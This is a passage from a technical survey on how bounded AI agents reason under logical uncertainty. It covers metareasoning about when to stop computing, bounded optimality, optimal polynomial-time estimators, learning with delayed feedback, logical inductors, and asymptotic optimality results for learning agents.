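Proof that a thin prior works would be the strongest result in favour of the updateless position. Someone would have to construct a computable prior and prove two things about the agent that uses it. First, in problems like the running example, where the payoff after each result depends only on the action taken then, the agent does as well in the long run as one that updates on everything. Second, it pays in muggings that depend on any digit beyond a stated level of difficulty, however much it later learns.

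A proof of a precise version of Soto's objection would count against it. The proof would show that every computable rule for choosing when to fix a policy acts too early in some problems and too late in others, and that no agent can tell the two kinds apart without doing the mathematics it was supposed to postpone. Demski would be surprised if there were a principled way to choose the right moment, but also if nothing formal could be said about it. Even given such a proof, a rule could still work well in the problems an agent actually meets, so the choice of rule would depend on how common each kind of problem is.

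## Treating each computation as an experiment

According to the fifth position, an agent with limited computing power needs no special theory of belief about mathematics. Running a computation is an act like running an experiment. It takes time, and the agent learns something from the result. The agent should run a computation if it expects the result to improve its choices by more than the time is worth. Ordinary decision theory and learning theory cover acts of this kind.

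This means Savage's bettor should compute the remote digit of π only if the computation costs less than it is worth. I. J. Good took a similar view. Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that he distinguished perfect rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation.

### Acting before a proof is finished

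*Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) applies this idea to a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from premises in propositional logic. The program adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and rewrites everything as a list of clauses. Each clause lists simple statements, at least one of which must be true. A path picks one statement from each clause, and it is open if it never includes both a statement and its negation. An open path describes a way for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, so the conclusion follows if there are no open paths.

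For example, to check that "A or B" and "not A" together imply B, the program adds "not B" and splits "A or B" into two paths. One path contains both A and "not A", and the other contains both B and "not B". Both paths are contradictory, so B follows.

With 20 clauses of three statements each, there are 3^20 paths, or about 3.5 billion. A contradiction within the first five clauses rules out all of the roughly 14 million paths that begin the same way, so the program can skip them and still track what share of the paths it has covered. It stops and answers "no" if it finds an open path, and can answer "yes" only once it has covered every path.

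An agent that has to act sooner can use Bayes' rule. Let w be the claim that the conclusion follows, and let S be the fact that the program has covered a certain share of the paths without finding an open one. If w is true, S is certain, so

P(w given S) = P(w) / (P(w) + P(S given not-w) × (1 − P(w))).

Horvitz and Klein estimated the two inputs by running the program on 750 randomly generated problems. The conclusion followed in 30% of them. In the other 70%, the program had only a 20% chance of searching 40% of the paths without finding an open one. So if it has searched that many and found none open, the probability of w rises from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68. Sorting the statements within each clause beforehand helps the program find open paths sooner, so the same amount of fruitless search raises the probability to 0.84.

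These problems used only four basic statements, so a 16-row truth table would have settled each one almost at once. But the experiment shows how an agent might get its probabilities for an unfinished proof from its record on similar problems.

Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if w is true and nothing otherwise. Compared with the sure payment, the bet gains 0.4 if w is true and loses 0.6 if w is false. Horvitz and Klein define a threshold probability at which two actions are equally good. This threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain, which here is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. The agent should therefore prefer the sure payment before the search, when the probability of w is 0.3, and the bet at the 40% mark, when it is 0.68.

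The agent could also keep searching. The net value of a computation is the expected payoff from acting afterwards, minus the expected payoff from acting now, minus the loss from the delay. Suppose a bit more search would cut the share of false claims that survive from 20% to 10%. At the 40% mark, the agent has about a 16% chance of finding an open path during this search. If it does, it takes the payoff of 0.6 instead of making a bet that would have returned nothing. The extra search therefore adds about 0.16 × 0.6, or nearly 0.1, to the expected payoff, and the agent should continue if the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

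Looking only one step ahead can make an agent undervalue a search. Before searching, the agent plans to take the 0.6. Checking a single path can't raise the probability of w from 0.3 to above 0.6, so a one-step estimate gives the check no value. A search of 40% of the paths, however, has a 44% chance of finding no open path, and betting is then worth 0.68 instead of 0.6. On average, this search adds about 0.036. Horvitz and Klein give a formula for the value of checking any number of further paths, though they note that researchers usually look only one step ahead to keep the calculation manageable.

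The method requires knowing the size of the search. In first-order logic, which includes "for every" and "for some", the number of paths can keep growing as the program works, so an agent searching for a proof in arithmetic can't tell what fraction of the possibilities it has covered. Horvitz and Klein suggest estimating the size from experience with similar problems, but leave this for later research.

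### When to stop thinking

Suppose an agent has one choice to make and can wait as long as it likes. A safe action gives a reward of 0.6. Of two other actions, one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the agent considers them equally likely to be the good one. It could find out which is which by proving or refuting some claim. Each day of searching for a proof or refutation succeeds with probability 0.1, however long the agent has already searched.

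One more day of search gives a 0.1 chance of raising the payoff from 0.6 to 1, so it adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the expected payoff. If each day of search also reduces the payoff by c, the agent should search when c is below 0.04. If the search fails, the agent faces the same choice the next day, so it should continue until it has an answer. This takes 10 days on average, so the expected net payoff is 1 − 10c.

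Now suppose that thinking costs nothing but the agent discounts later payoffs by a factor δ per day. If it searches until it has an answer, the value V of this plan satisfies

V = δ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × V), so V = 0.1δ / (1 − 0.9δ).

This is more than 0.6 if δ is above 0.6/0.64 = 0.9375. The table shows the value of searching for up to a given number of days and then taking the safe action if the claim is still open.

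| Longest search | No cost | Cost 0.02 a day | Cost 0.05 a day | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 day | 0.640 | 0.620 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.576 |
| 10 days | 0.861 | 0.730 | 0.535 | 0.644 | 0.489 |
| 50 days | 0.998 | 0.799 | 0.501 | 0.655 | 0.474 |

If searching carries no penalty and later rewards are not discounted, a longer limit is always better, so the agent never has a reason to stop. This does no harm if the search is sure to succeed eventually. But if the claim is undecidable, the agent searches forever and gets nothing, although it could have taken 0.6 on any day.

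Knowing about this danger doesn't help by itself. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that the claim is undecidable. Another day of search still has a positive chance of success and costs nothing, so it still looks worthwhile. The long-run average reward causes the same trouble, because it ignores any finite delay. (An agent that trusts its later self to act can also postpone forever, for a different reason.)

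Even a small penalty for searching is enough to stop the agent. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 per day and the agent starts out 10% sure the claim is undecidable. Each failed day makes this more likely. After 21 failed days, the probability is above one half, another day of search is worth less than 0.02, and the agent takes the safe action. The agent can stop without recognising that the claim is undecidable, which no program can do for every undecidable claim.

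However, a fixed daily penalty for thinking can't be exactly right over an endless future. Russell and Subramanian point out that utilities have a finite range, so the penalty can't keep accumulating indefinitely. At 0.02 a day, 50 days of thinking would cancel the whole payoff of 1. Discounting avoids this problem because the payoff shrinks towards zero without becoming negative.

The example also assumes a 0.1 chance of success each day. But whether a search will succeed on day 7 is a mathematical fact, which the agent's program and the claim already determine. The agent needs a probability for that fact before it can decide whether to search, so it still needs some way to form beliefs about mathematics.

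### Choosing a program

Deciding how long to think also takes time. An agent could think about how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. An agent that made this choice perfectly before every action would rarely act.

Their solution is to optimise the program instead of each action or computation. Let M be a machine, let **E** be a set of environments with a probability for each, and let V(l, M, **E**) be the average utility that results when M runs program l. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

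l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), with l ranging over all programs that M can run.

If a machine can hold only finitely many programs, at least one of them meets this standard. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results at chess under tournament rules. A perfect chess player may still be impossible to build, because finding the best move could take 10^50 times too long. The time a program spends deciding what to think about counts against its score like any other time, so the regress doesn't arise.

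Finding the best program is a separate problem, which Russell and Subramanian solve for simple agents that have a fixed list of procedures, each with a known running time and expected quality of result. With a fixed deadline, the agent should run the procedure with the highest expected quality among those that finish in time. If the result instead loses a fixed amount of value c per unit of time, the agent should run the procedure with the highest expected quality minus c times its running time.

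When the deadline is unknown, it can be better to run several procedures in a row. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected value of 0.25. In a simulation of a mail-sorting machine, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived at the most profitable rate, about six a minute.

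Russell and Subramanian also show how to prepare for any deadline. The agent runs the best program for a time budget of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline. This works because, for a deadline T, the first budget of at least T is less than 2T, and the budgets up to and including it add up to less than 4T.

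An agent with endless time could organise its thinking this way, but the doubling method doesn't determine when the agent should stop. Russell and Subramanian have to specify a quality level at which the program should stop, and this level depends on how the value of an answer falls with time. If the value never falls, as in the first column of the table, there may be no such level.

Bounded optimality also provides little guidance on how to reason about a single mathematical world. If **E** contains just one deterministic environment, the best program has the right actions written into it and doesn't need to reason. The standard provides guidance on reasoning only if the program has to handle many problems and can't store all the answers.

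### Guesses about many questions

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, makes the same point about probabilities. The best guess for any single question is the probability that matches the true answer, 0 or 1, so one can compare methods of guessing only over a class of questions. Judging them by their worst case doesn't work either, because the safest method is then to answer 1/2 every time unless one can solve the problem exactly. MacFie concludes that one should judge them by their average score over the questions that come up in practice.

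*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) turns this into a mathematical theory. It starts with an example in which a friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers 10 to 1 odds that the number is composite. The prime number theorem gives a probability of about 6% that a number of this size is prime. Mental arithmetic shows that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 and brings it to about 22%. The bet is worth accepting at any probability above 1/11, or about 9%, so one should accept. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but the same method would make money over many licence plates.

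In the general theory, there is a probability distribution over yes-or-no questions for each size k. An estimator P is a program that reads a question and outputs a number within a time polynomial in k. Its error is the average of (P − v)² over the distribution, where v is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

error of P at size k ≤ error of Q at size k + ε(k),

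where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on. For example, suppose that 90% of the answers are yes and no efficient program can tell which. Always answering 0.9 gives an average error of 0.09, while always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Kosoy uses squared error because it rewards an estimator for giving its real expectation.

Kosoy proves that optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Under certain conditions, among the questions to which an optimal estimator assigns a value between 0.6 and 0.7, the share whose answer is yes approaches that range. If two claims can't both be true, adding their estimates gives an estimate that one of them is true. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same estimates on average.

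Under some conditions, estimates can still make sense given a false assumption, as long as it is hard enough to tell that the assumption is false. This makes it somewhat meaningful to ask what would follow if a digit of π were odd, but only for a reasoner who can't easily find out that it is even. It doesn't cover the muggings of the previous section, because the agent there has already computed the digit.

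The running example doesn't fit the theory as it stands. On day t there is only one question, whether the 2^t-th digit is 1. If one trivial program always answers 0 and another always answers 1, then every day one of them has no error. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as both of them at every size, so its error must shrink to almost nothing. If no efficient program can predict the digits, this problem therefore has no optimal estimator. Kosoy uses the same idea to rule out optimal estimators for other problems in which the answer depends only on the size.

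A logical inductor avoids this problem because its prices only have to resist exploitation by traders over many days. To use Kosoy's theory, one can replace the question for day t with a question about the digit at a random position between 2^t and 2^(t+1). If half of the digits in that range are ones and efficient programs can't predict them better than chance, 0.5 is an optimal estimate.

The two main results on when optimal estimators exist both use a version of the definition that allows slower convergence. The first applies to every problem, but the estimator needs "advice", a short extra text for each size that may be hard or even impossible to compute. In the proof, the advice is the best short program for that size.

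The second result covers problems for which an efficient program can generate random questions together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. Such a program can exist even if answering a given question is hard. For example, an agent can multiply two large primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 3. It knows the answer because it chose the primes, although factoring the product may be far beyond its ability.

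The estimator then learns by practice:

1. It generates a large set of examples.
2. It runs every program up to a certain length on all of them, with a time limit for each.
3. It picks the program with the smallest total squared error and runs that program on the real question.

The estimator needs no advice if the example generator needs none. But the method uses random bits, which an isolated agent would have to replace with pseudorandom ones.

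Someone still has to choose the distribution of questions, which MacFie considers one reason why two people might reasonably give different probabilities for the same claim. Bets on open-ended claims are also harder to settle. Checking whether 7614829 is prime takes a predictable time, so anyone can settle a bet on it. Kosoy contrasts this bet with one on the claim that there are no odd perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors). Finding a counterexample might take an unknown time, no direct check could confirm the claim, and a proof settles the bet only for someone who is certain that the axioms are consistent. MacFie restricts his theory to questions that a program can always settle, because a bet on any other claim might never have a defined result.

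### Practice before the first choice

Generating examples lets an agent improve its guesses without making any real choices. Demski and Kosoy disagreed in 2019 about how far such practice can go and how a theory should describe it.

Demski argues that an agent that learns only from reward has to act in order to learn. If it also tries to predict what it sees, it can learn a great deal by watching, even though predicting well isn't its goal. Demski thinks reasoning can similarly let an agent learn about a kind of situation before it has seen one. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by playing games in their head. They should then be limited by thinking time, and shouldn't need thousands of real games. An agent might likewise make up mathematical puzzles to exercise its reasoning. Demski would include questions that no finite computation settles, because any rule for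 excluding them might exclude useful questions too.

He accepts that one can judge a learner only over a long sequence of problems, because any learner may do badly on a particular one. But he adopts a condition, which he credits to Jack Gallagher, that the agent must not rely on being given the sequence and must work out for itself which hypothetical situations resemble its own. One of Demski's earlier proposals, averaging decision theory, doesn't meet this condition because it scores a strategy by its average result over a supplied series of past problems. If the series shows how often Omega pays out in the mugging with a digit of π, the agent learns to hand over the $100. But whoever wrote the series has already answered the hard question of which cases count as similar.

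Kosoy starts from what an agent should achieve, usually a bound on its regret, and leaves open how it works inside. If making up puzzles helps, one should be able to state the advantage as a guarantee and prove it. If learning theory shows that no agent can have some property, then an agent can't gain it by reasoning either. Kosoy also doubts that formal logic adds much. An agent can run any program only for a limited time, and Kosoy expects that proving theorems about longer runs would be either intractable or no better than a simpler method. Kosoy doesn't think chess is a counterexample, because an agent must first learn the rules from a series of experiences. Demski replied that he meant an agent with enough experience to learn the rules but not enough to learn to play well.

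Kosoy then proposed Turing reinforcement learning, a way for an agent to practice by thinking, without formal logic. The agent has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time, and its hypotheses may describe parts of the world as the output of a program. Suppose some part of the world behaves like a program that is short but slow. The agent can learn this from a few observations, but it can't run the program fast enough to act on the result. A much longer program gives the same outputs quickly, but discovering it from the world alone would take a huge number of observations. In its spare time, the agent can run both programs on many inputs, learn that they agree, and then use the fast one.

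Suppose the short program takes 20 bits to write, the long, fast one takes 1,000, and each example provides about one bit of evidence. Learning the fast program from the world alone would take about 1,000 real observations. An agent that can also practice on the computer needs only about 20, and can compute the rest of the examples itself.

Demski agreed that this would capture part of what he meant, and Kosoy agreed that practising on programs one can run is a good idea. They still disagreed about the importance of logic. Demski pointed to logical induction, which had given him a precise account of what it means to conjecture well, though nobody could run it in practice. Kosoy said that logical induction had also encouraged a move towards hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but didn't think logic was the important part of logical induction.

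Kosoy sketched a theorem that would settle much of this, but had not worked out the details. The theorem would show that an agent can exploit any combination of a fact about the world and a mathematical fact, given enough real observations and enough computed examples. The number of observations needed would depend on the complexity of the fact about the world, and the number of examples on the complexity of the mathematical fact. A matching lower bound would have to show that an agent without the computed examples needs far more real observations. Together, these results would express the gain from practicing on computed examples as an ordinary learning guarantee.

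Proving Demski's broader claim would require a different theorem. It would have to show that, for some class of decision problems, an agent that also reasons about claims no finite computation can settle chooses well from the start, while every agent with the same computing power that learns only from finished computations does badly. A proof that learning from finished computations can always do as well with only moderately more computing power would show that Kosoy is right.

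The isolated agent already has the full text of the world's program, so everything it still has to learn is mathematical. Unlike a BRIA, it sees no rewards, so it can practice only on examples it computes, and it must find the relevant ones itself. Discounting may put most of the weight on its first few choices, so it matters how much it can learn before making them.

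## What guarantees in the limit are worth

Most of the theorems supporting these positions concern the limit. A logical inductor's prices approach suitable values as the days pass, and a BRIA's average reward eventually reaches whatever reward some option reliably gives. An agent with endless time will reach any given day, but it must also act on every day before then. The theorems' usefulness to the agent depends on how late the results of its choices arrive, how long it takes to learn from them, and how one adds up its rewards.

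### Results that arrive later and later

An isolated agent learns what a bet has earned only by computing the payoff. Suppose that in the running example it has t² steps of computing on day t, and that finding the n-th binary digit of π takes about n steps. By day 1,024 it has had about 358 million steps in total. That is enough to compute the digit at position 268,435,456, which settles the bet from day 28, but not the digit at position 536,870,912, which would settle the bet from day 29. So the agent knows the outcomes of 28 of its first 1,024 bets. It will learn the outcome of the bet from day 60 after about 1.5 million days, or 4,100 years.

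In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study how to predict the results of computations that are too large to run by observing smaller ones. An example is predicting where a ball ends up in a large simulated environment after many runs of small environments. In their setting, a forecaster predicts each outcome in an infinite sequence. It sees each outcome only after a delay, which can grow without limit, and it may never see some outcomes at all. They assume the outcomes are generated by chance, which avoids the question of what probability a mathematical fact should have.

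The usual aim is again for average regret to go to zero, with regret now measured in losses against the best forecaster on a list. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that long delays can make this impossible. In their example, forecasters predict one fair coin once, a second coin 10 times, a third 100 times and so on, and see how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The loss is the squared error. An honest forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and loses 0.25 per prediction. A gambler always gives heads a probability of 1 and loses either 0 or 1. If the first three coins land tails and the next three land heads, tails and heads, the total losses are:

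| After coin | It landed | Predictions so far | Honest forecaster's loss | Gambler's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | tails | 111 | 28 | 111 |
| 4 | heads | 1,111 | 278 | 111 |
| 5 | tails | 11,111 | 2,778 | 10,111 |
| 6 | heads | 111,111 | 27,778 | 10,111 |

Each coin accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far, so one correct guess outweighs all the gambler's earlier losses. If a second gambler always predicts tails, then after every coin one of the two has been right about it and has lost at most 0.1 per prediction overall. The honest forecaster's average regret is therefore at least 0.15 after every coin, even though nobody could have made better predictions. Other forecasters can't avoid regret either, because whichever way they lean on a coin, it lands the other way half the time.

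Giving later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts about equally, works for these coins but fails if the k-th coin is predicted 10^(10^k) times. One could choose new weights for that case, but Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor object that fitting the weights to each environment amounts to building in the right forecaster from the start.

The same thing can happen with digits of π. Suppose the agent can bet on one digit every day until it has computed that digit, and each digit takes ten times as long to compute as the one before. A policy of always betting then averages more than 0.9 after a digit that is 1 and less than 0.1 after a digit that is 0, so half the time its record looks far better than the sure 0.6.

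### Scoring only what has had time to settle

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's solution is an algorithm called EvOp, which compares forecasters on fewer predictions:

1. For each pair of forecasters, it finds a day on which their predictions differ by more than some margin.
2. It waits until it has seen that day's outcome, then looks for the next day on which they differ.
3. It compares their losses on these days alone, and scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival, with a small handicap for those further down the list.
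4. It copies the prediction of the forecaster with the best score.

In the coin example, each coin now counts only once. A gambler loses 0.5 per coin on average and the honest forecaster loses 0.25, so after 100 coins the gambler should be about 25 behind, though chance typically shifts this gap by about 5. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if some forecaster on the list makes the best possible predictions for a series of outcomes, and eventually sees all of those outcomes, EvOp's losses on that series approach that forecaster's.

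This takes an extremely long time. Even the 20th coin lands only after about 10^19 predictions. In the running example, an agent that waits for each result before making its next test could test on days 9, 12, 23 and 293, and then not again until a day whose number has 30 digits. An agent that assumes different digits are unrelated could learn from all 28 results it has by day 1,024, but it would need a reason for that assumption.

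The general bound has the same form. If g(n) is the longest delay for the n-th prediction and h(n) is the longest wait before the forecasters next disagree, the time EvOp needs grows like repeatedly applying g and then h. The number of repetitions depends on how sure one wants to be. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement". If some outcomes never arrive, as with programs that never halt, there is no bound.

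*Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) describes a less drastic approach for a single learner. The learner knows which results are outstanding, so it can adjust how fast it learns, even if delays grow without limit. It does this by counting each outstanding result at its largest possible size. On day 1,024 of the running example, 996 of the 1,024 results are outstanding. The adjustment can't defeat the gamblers either, because the coin argument applies to every forecaster.

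EvOp also has limitations that more time wouldn't fix. It may not find the best forecaster on the list if none is perfect, and its probabilities for a claim and its negation need not add up to 1. The proof assumes that chance produces the outcomes. It extends to fixed sequences that are random in the standard mathematical sense, but no program can predict those better than chance. Extending it to computations would require a definition of sequences that merely look random to efficient forecasters, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor knew of no satisfactory one.

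### Patience in logical induction, and late rewards for a BRIA

*Logical Induction* applies the same idea when it uses thinly spread weightings to test whether sentences look random. The paper calls a weighting patient if, for some fixed function f that measures the delay, the total weight between day n and day f(n) never exceeds some constant. If f(n) is 2^n, a weighting that counts only days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on is patient, but one that gives every day a weight of 1 is not. The test uses only patient weightings, but its conclusion covers every day. If the digits in the running example pass, the day-t price of the 2^t-th digit approaches 0.5 however late the proofs arrive.

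If the sentences don't look random in this way, a delay in settling them weakens the guarantee. Suppose someone averages the market's errors over a series of days that an efficient program can pick out, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this average keeps returning to zero, but it may move away in between. They prove that it converges to zero if the series is so sparse that a program can settle each sentence before the next one comes up. In the running example, days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 are far enough apart, but the number of the next such day has nearly 20,000 digits.

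An agent that uses these prices in the running example doesn't need to know what it has earned. It compares the price of the digit with 0.6, and the market updates its prices based on whatever the deductive process has proved. Late results are a bigger problem when the agent has to learn from its own exploration.

A BRIA is in a worse position, because the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues use needs each reward immediately to update the hypotheses' accounts. The two obvious ways to run the auction with late rewards both fail.

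Suppose first that a hypothesis pays its bid at once and receives the reward when the agent has computed it. Suppose also that the sure payment is only 0.3, so the agent should bet on the digit every day, and that the hypothesis promises 0.49 for doing so. If the hypothesis starts with 2 units of money, it can pay for only a few dozen bets in the first 1,024 days, because at most 28 rewards have come back by then. The agent takes the 0.3 on the other days. It therefore keeps rejecting a hypothesis that has kept its promises on average, which violates the coverage requirement.

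If the hypothesis pays only when the reward arrives, one that promises 0.9 for the digit and first bets on day 100 won't have to pay for that bet until about day 16 billion. It can win every auction until then, and the agent overestimates its reward by an average of 0.4 a day.

The guarantee about sure payments still holds, because the agent does not need to wait when it can work out on the day what an option pays, as it can with the 0.3.

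### Why nobody can compute how long learning takes

No program can name, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which a logical inductor's price for φ stays within ε of its limit. If one could, we could compute the limit to any precision by running the market until that day and reading off the price. Since the limiting prices are coherent, this would give a computable coherent prior over arithmetic, and no such prior exists.

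Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result by a different route. They rule out even a program that must name the right day when φ is a theorem but may name any day when it isn't. With such a program, one could find out whether a given φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the one the program names on which the price is still below 1 by at least that margin. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so only the second succeeds. The searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do in every case.

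The price a logical inductor assigns to any single sentence settles by some day, and someone might happen to know which day. But no general method can find that day, whichever logical inductor one uses.

The argument from coherent limits also applies to conditioning on theorems. Demski's approximations and Eisenstat's prior both give computable probabilities each day and become coherent in the limit, so their convergence has no computable bound. Mercier and colleagues compare this with statistics, where theorems describe how fast an estimate improves as the sample grows. They argue that sensible scientists rely on a limit theorem with finite data only if the convergence rate is reasonable. They point out that nobody has a similar guarantee on how quickly the fluctuations shrink with more computing time for probabilities that a program can only approach.

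A logical inductor can set any prices at all on finitely many days, even the first 10^100, and still meet the definition, so no theorem about all logical inductors can guarantee a good price on a particular day. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, says the theory still lacks, among other things, usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task.

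A BRIA that runs the auction has a computable bound on its waiting time if rewards arrive immediately. If accounts start at zero and the i-th hypothesis gets the earlier allowance of 1/(n × i²) on day n, a hypothesis that always keeps its promises can bid any promise in full once its allowances add up to 1, and the agent can't reject it after that. With these allowances, the 2nd hypothesis on the list reaches this point on about day 31, the 3rd on about day 4,550, the 5th after 40 billion days and the 10th after about 10^43 days. A logical inductor has no such computable bounds for theorems in general. But the BRIA's bounds are useful only if a good hypothesis comes very early in the list, and they don't cover the digit bets, because the definition of a pseudorandom payoff refers only to the limit.

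Bounds are easier to find when there are few possibilities. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) considers agents that know their deterministic world is one of a finite list. It bounds the number of days on which such agents do worse than the best policy by more than a chosen amount.

### Average, total and discounted loss

Suppose an agent earns 1 on each day it chooses well and 0 on each day it errs. If it errs on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 errors in the first million days. Its average reward approaches 1, the best possible, but its total loss grows without limit. The table compares this agent with two others, using a discount factor of 0.9.

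| Days with an error | Long-run average reward | Total loss | Share of discounted reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1 | unlimited | 34% |
| 1 to 22 | 1 | 22 | 90% |
| every day from day 100 | 0 | unlimited | 0.003% |

The first and second agents have the same long-run average, and the third has the worst, although it is almost perfect under discounting.

A BRIA's guarantees are about averages, so it may keep making errors forever on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the auction, the total allowances limit how far the agent can overestimate. Both this total and the number of errors on such days grow like the logarithm of the number of days.

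A logical inductor does better than this with provable patterns. The probability it assigns to each day's theorem eventually stays above 0.99, so the powers of 2 can't remain exceptions forever. But there is no computable bound on the number of days when the probability is below 0.99, so the total error can still be arbitrarily large.

Solomonoff induction, which predicts bits by considering every program and giving shorter ones more weight, has a stronger guarantee. Suppose a program of k bits generates the sequence. Each day, the probability that the method gives to the correct next bit falls short of 1 by some amount. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) restates a known theorem that these shortfalls add up to at most k × ln 2 plus a constant over the infinite sequence. For a program of 100 bits, that is about 69 plus the constant. The method can therefore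 give the correct bit a probability below 1/2 only a limited number of times.

However, no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. The theorem also assumes that the whole sequence is computable, but an agent may face a mixture of predictable and unpredictable facts. Suppose every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the others follow no rule. Researchers already knew that a version of the method learns such a pattern, but had found no bound on how quickly. The 2026 paper gives upper bounds.

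Discounting makes it more serious that we don't know how fast a logical inductor learns. With a factor of 0.9, the first 22 days carry about 90% of the weight, and they may be over long before the inductor's prices are any good. A more patient agent might use a factor of 0.999999, which spreads the same share over about 2.3 million days, but in the running example it will have settled only 61 of its digits by then. For any given market and pattern, some factor is close enough to 1 that the agent learns in time for it to matter. But no computable bound on the learning time covers every sentence, so there is no general way to choose that factor in advance.

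### What agents that observe can achieve

To see whether the isolated agent's troubles come from its lack of observations, we can compare it with the agents in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which see an observation and a reward after every action. These agents know only that their world is deterministic and that some program computes it.

Lattimore and Hutter judge the agent each day by its discounted future rewards, so past mistakes don't count. They rescale these values to make different days comparable. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world of this kind, the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all days so far goes to zero, so it may make serious errors forever on a shrinking share of days.

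They prove that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard if a program can compute the discount weights. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. An agent that meets the standard must at some point stop taking long runs of "down", because each run loses a fixed share of the value still to come. Now consider a second world that is identical up to that point, after which a long enough run of "down" makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never completes the run, so it sees the same rewards in both worlds. Its value in the second world is at most 1/2, while the best policy's is at least 3/4. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of about 29 days is enough.

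Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, report that an agent called Inq meets the strong standard with the usual kind of discounting by exploring at random. Its probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn and falls to zero over time. The 2011 proof doesn't apply to Inq because a random explorer can keep trying long runs of exploration without reducing its expected value by a fixed amount.

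No deterministic program can meet the weak standard either. For any such program, there is a world that runs it, gives a reward of 0 for the action it chooses and gives 1 for the other. The agent never gets any reward, although it could have got 1 every day by choosing differently. Having the full text of the world's program, as the isolated agent does, wouldn't help. A BRIA would get nothing too, but Oesterheld and colleagues wouldn't count this as a failure, because their criterion doesn't depend on what untaken options would have yielded. Lattimore and Hutter note that such a world is about as complex as the agent itself and that the real world doesn't generally seem adversarial. They worry more about worlds that contain other learners, where the agent and the other learners could keep growing more complex to outwit each other.

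The weak standard can be met with ordinary discounting if a program need not be able to carry out the policy. Lattimore and Hutter's agent follows the best policy for the first world, in a list of all possible worlds, that fits everything it has seen. On day n it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, and each burst lasts about log n days. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed number of days, so the agent will eventually try any plan that shows its current theory to be wrong. With natural logarithms, it explores on about 100 of the first million days.

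Even the weak standard can't be met if the agent is too far-sighted. Suppose the weight on day k is 1/(k(k+1)). On day t, half of the remaining weight then lies beyond day 2t, so the agent looks further ahead the older it gets. Testing a long-term plan may take as many days as the agent has already lived, and it can't keep running such tests and still meet the standard. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy, computable or not, meets the weak standard with these weights.

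They admit that their weak standard is somewhat arbitrary. One could instead require the number of serious errors to grow more slowly than log n, in which case the agent that errs on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would fail. They also say that in practice people usually care about what an agent does before the limit.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent judged afresh each day counts as optimal once it walks into a "hell" it can't escape. The best possible policy would do no better from there, so the gap between them is zero. They think any learning method faces this problem in worlds where some mistakes are permanent.

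Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. The event could be the agent's own destruction. They assume that the true world never permanently offers rewards close to the maximum. There is then always room for improvement, and an agent that must do well in every computable world has to keep trying everything in case something yields more reward. If every attempt carried a 1% risk of destruction, an agent would have a 99.996% chance of being destroyed within 1,000 attempts.

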